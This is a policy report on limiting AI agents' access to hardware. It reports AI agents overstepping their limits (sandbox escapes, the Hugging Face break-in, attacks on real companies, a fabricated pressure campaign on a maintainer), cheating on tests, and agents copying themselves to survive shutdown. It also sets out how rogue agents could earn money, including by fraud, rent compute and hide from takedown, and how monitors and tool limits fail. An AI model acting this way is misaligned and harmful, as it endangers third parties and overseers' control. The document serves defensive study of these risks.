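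Some agents could copy themselves without renting an AI chip. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that use a commercial model over the internet. Such an agent has to copy only its own program, instructions and memory, which fit on a very cheap server, and it pays the model's provider for answers. It is unclear whether an acquisition ban should count these purchases as renting compute. If it does, almost every agent in use today breaks the ban. If it doesn't, an agent can multiply without acquiring much hardware, although the provider can still close its account.

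### METR's model of rogue replication

In 2024, METR published a model of *rogue replication*, in which AI agents that nobody controls grow into a large population. The model has five stages: the weights leave the developer, the agents earn money, they obtain compute, they multiply, and they evade attempts to shut them down.

*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. Weights can leave the developer's control if the developer publishes them, a thief steals them, or the AI copies them to an outside machine. Publication is by far the easiest route, though people tend to worry most about an AI copying itself out. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a person could download one and tell it to survive.

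An AI that escapes without its weights is much easier to stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so as a last resort someone could have found those machines and unplugged them. The agents also didn't copy their weights or look for replacement compute, though an agent trying to survive a shutdown would have had reason to.

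METR used business email compromise as an example of how AI agents might earn money. In this fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask a company for a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The estimate shows that the money exists, but agents would have to outcompete the human criminals already in the business, and banks would probably tighten their checks long before the agents reached that share.

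An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't openly sign a contract with a cloud firm, but METR thought it could use front companies to get past basic customer checks. It might also buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. METR estimated that these chips made up roughly a tenth of the capacity then available for running AI models. Someone would have to unpack and install the chips and pay the electricity bill, so an AI that buys chips needs human help that an AI renting them doesn't.

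Agents that earn more than they cost can spend the surplus on more computers and run a copy on each. To avoid a shutdown, they could spread out over many small sites. METR consulted specialists and concluded that agents that made good use of known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of these sites.

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, but an agent could still fail at any of the five stages. People at METR disagreed about how large a population of rogue agents could become, and the organisation gave the threat a lower priority than others. That ranking seems reasonable, because an agent that could manage all five stages would have to be very capable, and AI systems inside the leading companies would probably reach that level first and have far more compute. A rogue population could also be very hard to eradicate but still too small to threaten a country.

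Since 2024, parts of this scenario have begun to appear in practice, mostly one at a time. In a December 2025 study, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In February 2026, the developers of a platform called Conway claimed to have made an AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news summary of a study by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hayum thinks agents were limited at that time but have improved considerably since.

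Hayum distinguishes the agents that escaped in 2026 from what he calls *sovereign agents*, which would obtain compute, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. He suggests that an agent might become sovereign because someone told it to survive, because its task was so long or difficult that it never ended, or because it concluded that surviving was the best way to do its job. The first case doesn't require a misaligned AI, since a person could give the instruction out of curiosity. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that his study also calls for international limits on publishing weights and for rules on who pays for the damage that sovereign agents cause.

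### Tests of whether AI can copy itself

AISI measures progress towards replication with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 tests of the skills a self-copying agent would need. In one test, the agent must pass a bank's identity checks, and in another it must buy compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of these tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

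The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and compute. They struggled to install themselves on a new machine and to keep their access to it. This is a problem for an acquisition ban, because obtaining compute, which the ban forbids, was among the steps the models did best.

AISI nevertheless thought that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success at each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. It could try again, but failed attempts get accounts blocked and make staff suspicious.

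A model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. AISI had not yet seen evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But an ordinary task could give a model a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it to free up resources. An agent in that position might just see copying itself to another machine as a sensible way to finish the job.

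*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed the quality of the evidence on eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. For autonomous replication, it relied on two 2025 studies with conflicting results. One tested a few integrated scenarios and found some evidence that models can replicate. The other, the original RepliBench paper, tested many separate tasks and found that models fell short of being able to replicate. Neither showed an AI that kept replicating without human help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

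Uuk and his colleagues therefore rated the evidence "speculative", their lowest grade. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, and the models in those studies are now well out of date, so the review offers little reassurance about new ones.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that AI agents could spread copies of themselves through a chain of test computers. But The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* stresses that those computers had weak defences, and that an agent outside the test would also have to find computers powerful enough to run it.

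Anthropic studied smaller models, which would find a suitable machine more easily. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), it found that models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could already do many of the separate tasks involved in replication. They struggled to complete the whole process reliably, although Anthropic demonstrated replication across a simplified test network. The company suggested that such models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

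Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He called the work interesting but saw some exaggeration by a company with something to sell. Jessica Ji of CSET thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the year's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction. Martin's complaint is fair about today's danger but less convincing about the next few years, because small models keep improving and the televisions are unlikely to be recalled.

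### Agents that pay for their own servers

An AI agent with enough money can rent computers instead of stealing them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps by which an agent could come to pay for its own operation without human involvement. An ordinary agent runs on a sponsor's account and stops when the sponsor closes it. An agent that earns and controls its own money no longer needs the sponsor, but it still stops if someone shuts down its server. Once it can rent new servers and copy itself onto them, shutting down one server no longer stops it. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own methods and code when a website blocks it or it loses a source of income.

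A population of copies persists, in Qu and colleagues' account, if new copies appear faster than people remove them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose there are 100 copies of an AI system, and in an average month the population gains 30% and loses 20%. After a year there would be about 314 copies. If the two rates were reversed, only about 28 would be left. Given enough time, even a small difference between the rates decides whether the population grows or dies out. But copies that share the same code behave alike, so a cloud firm that learned to recognise one might remove hundreds in a day. Average rates don't capture that risk, which is why the ability to adapt matters so much in their scheme.

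The agent can grow only if it earns at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the expected income over some period, such as a month. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting ordinary servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

For example, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 120 gigabytes and so needs two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. The budget below assumes that each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, which is within the range of recent prices, and that a month has 730 hours. The smaller items are guesses.

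| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Two chips, day and night | 3,650 |
| Outside tools | Paid data, software and accounts | 400 |
| Servers and storage | One ordinary server | 150 |
| Transaction fees | Transfers and currency exchange | 100 |
| Failures and retries | A fifth more chip time | 730 |
| **Total** | | **5,030** |

This is about what a person earns by working full time at $30 an hour. If chips cost twice as much, the total would be about $9,400. The cost per agent could be much lower, because one pair of chips can handle requests from several agents at once. Qu and colleagues also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $730 a month before other costs.

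The rent is modest, and the harder part is earning it honestly. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, enough for the dollar-an-hour model but only about a sixth of the budget in the table. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. A leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved since then, but the shop that Claude ran for Anthropic lost money, and Qu and colleagues know of no good benchmark that measures an agent's income and costs together.

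A single fraud that brought in $60,000 would pay for the deployment in the table for a year. An agent willing to steal therefore needs to succeed only occasionally, while one that relies on freelance income has to satisfy customers every week.

Payments are probably the easiest part to automate. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, so an agent can send and receive payments without a bank account in its own name. Some AI services and cloud firms accept cryptocurrency. *Self-replicating seedbox servers* suggests that agents may not need much intelligence to manage money. A person starts the first server, and after that, economic settings inherited from earlier servers determine when the software buys more. The developers tested the real code on a replica of the server market and the Bitcoin network before a full live launch. Their network distributes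 files, which can earn enough to cover a server's rent without the software having to win over customers.

### Compared with a large developer

A successful population of agents might be rich by criminal standards but still have little compute by the standards of an AI company. If it earned $200 million a year, the lower end of METR's fraud example, and spent all of it on deployments like the one in the table, it could run about 3,300 of them on 6,600 chips. It could reach that size quickly if nobody interfered, since twelve doublings turn one deployment into about 4,100.

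In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed about 100,000 chips of this class in a single data centre in Memphis. If a developer with that much compute had since expanded it three- to fourfold a year, the rate 80,000 Hours gives for leading companies, it would now have the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.6 million chips. The agents would have less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, but the agents' income would have to be more than a hundred times the estimate for them to match such a developer.

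AI systems that hide in small sites could run copies of a finished model on scattered servers almost as well as in one building, provided that each server can hold the model. They would struggle to train a new leading model, which takes many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, running for months. Hijacked household devices would be even worse than scattered servers. Anthropic suggests that small models might move from such devices to the processors in data centres, but the owners of those processors watch their bills and might notice the extra use.

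A rogue population would therefore have little chance of outcompeting a large developer at building better AI. If it kept the same weights, it would fall behind as companies trained new models. It could partly keep up by switching for free to each new open-weight model as it came out. It would still trail the best systems by some months, and defenders could use those systems to look for it.

Several thousand copies of an AI system, working around the clock, could run a very large fraud business or attack a great many clinics. They would depend on people's data centres, power stations and chip factories, so like any other AI, they would have a reason to keep people alive. If people found them, cloud firms could cut them off, and they couldn't make new chips to replace the ones they lost. With that much compute, they could plausibly become a persistent and perhaps very expensive criminal nuisance.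 A takeover would require more, such as a much more capable model or control of a large developer's computers.

An AI running inside a leading AI company is already close to far more compute than an escaped AI could rent. METR has studied whether AI systems could start *rogue deployments* there, in which an AI runs on the company's own machines without its knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an AI might do this simply because companies train their models to pursue a task aggressively by whatever means they can find, and extra compute is often useful. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Its researchers don't see a reason for alarm yet, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, partly because they doubt that current models could hide the evidence of going rogue on a large scale. An agent that started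 a rogue deployment wouldn't have to rent or buy anything, so no cloud firm could refuse it. The only obstacle would be the company's own limits on what the agent may use.

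## Limiting the tools an AI system can use

An AI model only produces text. Other software turns some of that text into emails, payments or the movements of a machine, and whoever runs that software decides what the model can do. A company could therefore try to enforce a hardware restriction on its own agents by withholding tools that operate, design or buy equipment. How well this works depends on what other tools the agents have.

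### How an agent acts

Engineers call the software around a model its *harness*. An agent works in a loop of four steps:

1. The model proposes a call. It writes the name of a tool and the details, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Nothing has left the computer yet.
2. The harness checks the call. It can pass the call on, refuse it, or hold it until a person or another program approves it.
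3. The tool carries out the call, using whatever passwords, money and network connections it has.
4. The result, such as the text of a web page, goes back to the model, which then proposes its next call.

A *list of permitted tools* acts at the first two steps, because the harness shows the model only the listed tools and refuses calls to any others. *Human approval* acts at the second step, while the call is still a proposal. *Narrow credentials* act at the third. A credential is a password or key that gives a program access to a service, and a narrow one might let the agent read a calendar but not change it. *Network isolation* also acts at the third step, by blocking connections from the computer that runs the tool. A *spending cap* can act at the second or third step, but it is safer at the third, where the card issuer refuses the payment even if the harness has let it through. *Logging*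 records calls and results. It doesn't stop calls, but someone who reads the log in time can stop the next one.

Even a very short list of permitted tools can let an agent do a great deal. If the only tool on the list runs any program the agent writes, the agent can do almost anything the computer can do, and most of the protection has to come from limits on its credentials and network access, and from the card issuer.

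An AI agent's tools can run on the customer's computers instead of the AI company's. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which the agent runs them there in a walled-off sandbox. A factory could then set its own limits on an agent without relying on the AI company.

Tools that control machines work much like other tools. Anthropic is testing a Model Hardware Standard with laboratories and manufacturers. The standard gives each device simple commands to read a value, such as "get temperature", or to write one, such as "set temperature". A reference file lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. A company could therefore satisfy the operating ban by letting an agent read from an instrument but blocking every command that changes anything.

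Checking each command is harder when an agent combines many commands in a program. In Anthropic's tests, Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that did the whole alignment as a single command. A person who approves such a script approves all its movements at once.

### What a model can do and what its tools allow

Taking a tool away from an AI system doesn't remove its skill at using that tool. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in explaining how to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. An *inability* argument claims that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A *control* argument claims only that the AI could not cause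 one given the safeguards around it.

A hardware restriction enforced through tools supports only a control argument. The argument is that the measures restrict the AI and that neither the AI nor its users can get around them. The second part has to be checked again for every more capable model, even if the tools haven't changed.

Such checks are difficult because the harness also affects how capable a model seems. A company has to test its model with some harness, and a customer may later build a better one. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers probably won't find the best harness for a given task. The company would have to argue that later improvements to the harness will be too small to make the model dangerous, or that it can watch for them and repeat its assessment.

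Improving how a model handles information doesn't give it a camera, motor or arm. Skill with real equipment needs its own tests, because software tests don't measure physical ability and real parts slip and wear out. In the trials of the Model Hardware Standard, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused some errors.

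### Buying a circuit board without a hardware tool

Suppose the farmer from the earlier example uses an agent with no hardware tools, so it can't run a circuit-design program, a test bench or the irrigation valve. It has a browser, an email account and a payment card because it also orders seed and answers customers. If the farmer asks it for a soil-moisture sensor, the agent could get a circuit board for one with the calls below (the price is invented).

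| Call | Tool | Limit that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a published sensor design and download the files | Browser | List of permitted websites |
| 2. Adapt the design in a free online editor | Browser | List of permitted websites |
| 3. Open an account with an assembly service and confirm it by email | Browser and email | Approval for new accounts; a mailbox that accepts only known senders |
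| 4. Upload the files and get a price of $85 for five boards | Browser | Block on uploads |
| 5. Answer the factory's question about a part that is out of stock | Email | List of permitted recipients |
| 6. Pay | Card | Cap below $85; approval for payments |
| 7. Ask a farm worker to unpack a board and connect it | Email | Approval for messages |

The agent breaks the building ban by the second call and the acquisition ban by the sixth. The ban on hardware tools has no effect, because the agent never tries to use such a tool. The log would contain all seven calls, but it would help only if somebody read it in time to cancel the order.

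Each of the other limits has drawbacks. A list of permitted websites stops the agent at the first call, but if the list includes a big online marketplace, the agent could buy a finished sensor there instead. A cap of $50 blocks this payment, but the agent could order fewer boards or look for a cheaper factory. A list of permitted recipients blocks the message to the factory but not the one to the farm worker, whom the agent has good reason to write to. If the agent had no card, it could ask the worker to pay and claim the money back. Network isolation would stop the purchase at the first call, but it would also stop the seed orders and the replies to customers. The assembly service might also check its customer, but the farmer has no control over that.

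Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that got around a lack of money. Claude Mythos 5 wanted an account on a public website for sharing software. It needed an email address for the account and a phone number to get the address. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways to get money for one but failed. It then found a free email provider that the website accepted, and opened the account. This is a single case, and nobody had set a spending cap, but it suggests that a persistent agent may respond to a refused payment by looking for a free alternative.

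Removing hardware tools enforces most of the ban on operating hardware. The agent can't open the farmer's valve if it isn't connected to it. But an agent can still design and buy equipment with ordinary office tools, such as a browser, a mailbox and a payment card. To enforce the bans on building and acquiring hardware, a company would have to restrict those tools, and the agent is useful mainly because it can use them.

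### The price of narrower tools

An agent limited to twenty approved websites can't find a cheaper supplier on any other site, and one without hardware tools can't do laboratory work that people already find valuable. According to Anthropic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the Model Hardware Standard to run experiments on how cells or chemicals respond to different doses about three times as fast as before. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, an agent built a controller that restores a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. A strict ban on agents operating hardware would have prevented the first project and at least the testing in the second.

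Human approval keeps more of the agent's usefulness but takes up people's time. Suppose buying the board takes 60 calls, counting every page the agent opens, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 20 minutes, perhaps longer than the farmer would need to order a sensor himself. A company handling 1,000 such jobs a day would need 333 hours of review a day, or about 42 full-time staff. If people reviewed only the five calls that open an account, upload files, pay or write to somebody, it would take about 28 hours a day, or three to four staff.

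Requiring approval only for the calls that commit the agent to something seems a much better arrangement, provided that the approvers pay attention. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. Approvers may also lack the expertise to judge a request. For example, an approver who isn't an engineer could see that an agent is trying to send files to a circuit-board factory, but couldn't tell from the files what the board does.

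A second model can do some of this reading. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews calls that need special permission and, if one is risky, either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI later tested this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and the agents in those records weren't trying to get past a reviewer.

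### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported that agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The agents were told to attack a target and ran without the filters that normally block such work. The tests are therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary office agent would act against a real organisation, but they are good evidence about how well tool limits work against a determined agent.

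*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI had put its agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, where they could install software only through an internal service. It meant agents on separate tasks to work alone, but they left messages for one another through an unauthorised channel, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the channel.

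The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords, some internal data and administrator control of a group of machines. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted.

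Through logging, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI also had monitors that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

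In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose passwords Claude took and used. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

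In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and judged the other three more harshly. In July, the company had called them closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable.

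UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, although most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort. AISI had deliberately left its agents' internet access open so they could download the software they needed. It meant to isolate them only from its own other systems, and that isolation held.

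In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been active for three days by then. It found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

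Many of these cases arose partly because the agents could not complete their tasks as intended. At OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI had accidentally led some agents to believe that their task had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved even with the right instructions. Anthropic's fourth incident began after Claude tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

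The same thing can happen in office work. In May, OpenAI asked an agent in training to complete a spreadsheet using documents it needed the internet to open. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible, but the agent had no internet access, and it tried to break into the internal software service to get it. Anyone who takes away an agent's hardware tools and still asks it for a working sensor may be making the same mistake. An agent with limited tools therefore needs a task it can finish with them, or an easy way to stop and report that it can't.

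### What developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both began by tightening network controls. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations and putting risky work behind two separate layers of controls, so that one flaw shouldn't open a path to the internet. It also stopped giving new research jobs the shared password that many agents had used for the internal software service. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default, to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox, and to check the setup before every test.

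Anthropic also added a classifier, a small program trained to recognise one kind of behaviour, that checks the model's proposed tool calls for attempts to break out of a test environment. If it finds one, it blocks the call before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution and state its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement like "You do not have internet access" is false if somebody has misconfigured the network, and can mislead the model.

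OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in training or testing. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule might have stopped the run in June. UK AISI is building monitors that can block an action during a test, and it now requires a reason for any internet access.

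These measures slow the companies down. OpenAI (2026) said in its first notice that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and later reported significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, before it discovered any of the incidents. Developers accepted this slowdown for tests of cyberattacks, but it is much less certain that they would accept it for an agent that orders seed.

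### The case for isolation

Clymer and colleagues judge safety arguments by three standards: whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful AI. Isolation does well on the first two. It needs no new science, and an agent that truly can't reach anything can't order a circuit board, whatever its goals are. It is weak on the third because it works only while the AI can't find a way out, and a more capable AI is better at finding one. No argument got the top rating on all three. The highest-ranked were monitoring, testbeds and making models reason in text that people can read.

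The incidents are some evidence that isolation works. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This seems right, since all the harm passed through a connection that should not have existed. The company also searched records of recent internal tests run in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. Models did exploit some configuration mistakes, but they compromised nothing outside the sandbox.

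The Hugging Face incident is the main evidence against relying on isolation. OpenAI had set up and tested its isolation, and the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had left connected for convenience, so the incident supports having fewer connections more than it supports giving up on isolation.

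Monitoring can fail when a model's mistaken reasoning misleads the monitor, a weakness that blocking network connections doesn't have. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated.

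Changes to a model's instructions and harness can also reduce how often it tries to cause harm. In an OpenAI test of how often its model attacks systems outside its task, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's harness and instructions. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These improvements are large but come from better behaviour rather than narrower permissions, so a hardware restriction that relied on them would depend on the model's alignment. The most useful evidence would be a controlled comparison of the same agents doing the same tasks with broad and narrow permissions, but none of the three organisations has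 reported one.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the longer-term problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which widens if capability grows faster than control. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a wider gap doesn't prove control has failed, because the safeguards may have had a margin to spare. Tool limits probably have a comfortable margin against today's shopping assistants, but the events of July suggest they have little or none against the strongest models on hard tasks with the filters off.

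Full isolation closes every route in the circuit-board example at once. An isolated agent could still draw the board, but a person would have to take the file to the factory and could have an engineer read it first. Isolation is realistic for testing new models and for design work on a company's own files, but not for the farmer's assistant, which is useful only because it can reach other people.

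Leaving machines unconnected protects them even from an agent that escapes its sandbox, but connecting them is getting easier. Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and the Model Hardware Standard reduces this to hours or minutes.

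## Checks by chip sellers, laboratories and robot makers

An AI agent that gets past its own company's limits still needs a cloud firm to supply a server, a laboratory to run an experiment, or a robot to accept a command. Any of them can reject the request, whatever the AI's goals are. But most existing checks screen for forbidden customers or products, so they would miss an AI that orders something ordinary through an ordinary company.

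### Cloud firms and their customers

*Customer screening* means that a seller checks who is buying and what the purchase is for. Banks do it to catch money launderers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version for cloud firms, which would verify a large customer's identity, key staff, ultimate owners and stated purpose. A cloud firm can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it normally doesn't see what the customer runs on them.

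In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would have required American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers and report certain foreign transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even if enacted, the rule would have missed an AI that used an American's account.

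A different US rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch.

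The exporter must find out whether the data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects records of those checks, including each customer's direct and indirect owners. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies to a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company.

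Tracing ownership could expose an AI that hides behind a front company, because somebody has to ask who really owns it. But the rule is about countries, so an AI that used a French or American company would have no need to hide the company's ownership. The threshold is also far too high to catch a single agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a cybersecurity director who says that running a leading model takes 8 to 16 chips in a standard setup and 72 or more for some designs. Sixteen chips are about 2% of the threshold. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a customer could spend nearly $1.4 million a month without reaching it.

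The rule may also have a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told cloud firms that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Commerce Department authority over such services. Anyone who challenges the rule in court can argue that BIS would not have needed a new law if it already had that authority.

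Another approach is to add up how much computing each customer does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud firms calculate

compute = peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds × number of chips

and report the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. Take an agent that runs on 16 chips for 30 days. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of its peak, the total is about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The US government's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶, which this agent would take about 500 years to reach. An audit like this can detect a company that is secretly training a large model, but an agent that only needs somewhere to run looks like any other small customer.

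A customer can also divide its work among several cloud firms, so *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that the firms share information. Sharing would help more against a large population of rogue AI copies than against the first few. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection that customer screening conflicts with privacy rules, and questions whether closer monitoring of customers' activity would be legal or commercially viable at the necessary scale. Automated monitoring also has a poor record. A security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said of years of attempts to flag odd server behaviour, "we never really succeeded at that".

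The companies that run the leading models are probably better placed to notice an agent than the firms that rent out plain servers. *Signals in the Noise* points out that any agent relying on such a model has to send its reasoning through one of a few providers. Those providers can read the requests and close the account. An agent that runs an open-weight model on chips it rents avoids this check.

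The European Union has proposed two relevant laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) presents both as ways to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and describes the supply-chain monitoring in the Chips Act 2.0 as preparation for shortages. Neither was law by the end of November 2026, and the European Parliament had only a draft report on the cloud proposal. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says the draft report gives priority to building more data centres and setting common standards for "sovereign" clouds. More European data centres would give a rogue agent more places to rent from, unless the operators screen their customers.

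### Tracking chips and watching fabs

Governments can also keep track of the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the most systematic list of ways to do so. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They grade each measure by how ready the technology is. "High" means there are no technical obstacles, "medium" means the technology needs significant work, and "low" means it lacks even a working prototype. The last column below applies some of their measures to a different problem, an AI trying to get hardware.

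| Measure | Readiness | What it could reveal about an AI buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments from chip makers and distributors | High | Which company received the chips |
| Regular inspections of data centres | High | Missing chips, but not who rents the others |
| Location tracking built into the chips | Low | Whether somebody has moved a chip |
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High | A secret fab, whoever ordered it |
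| Inspecting existing fabs | Medium | Unauthorised designs or extra production |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer chips | Low | Purchases of gaming chips for small hidden sites |

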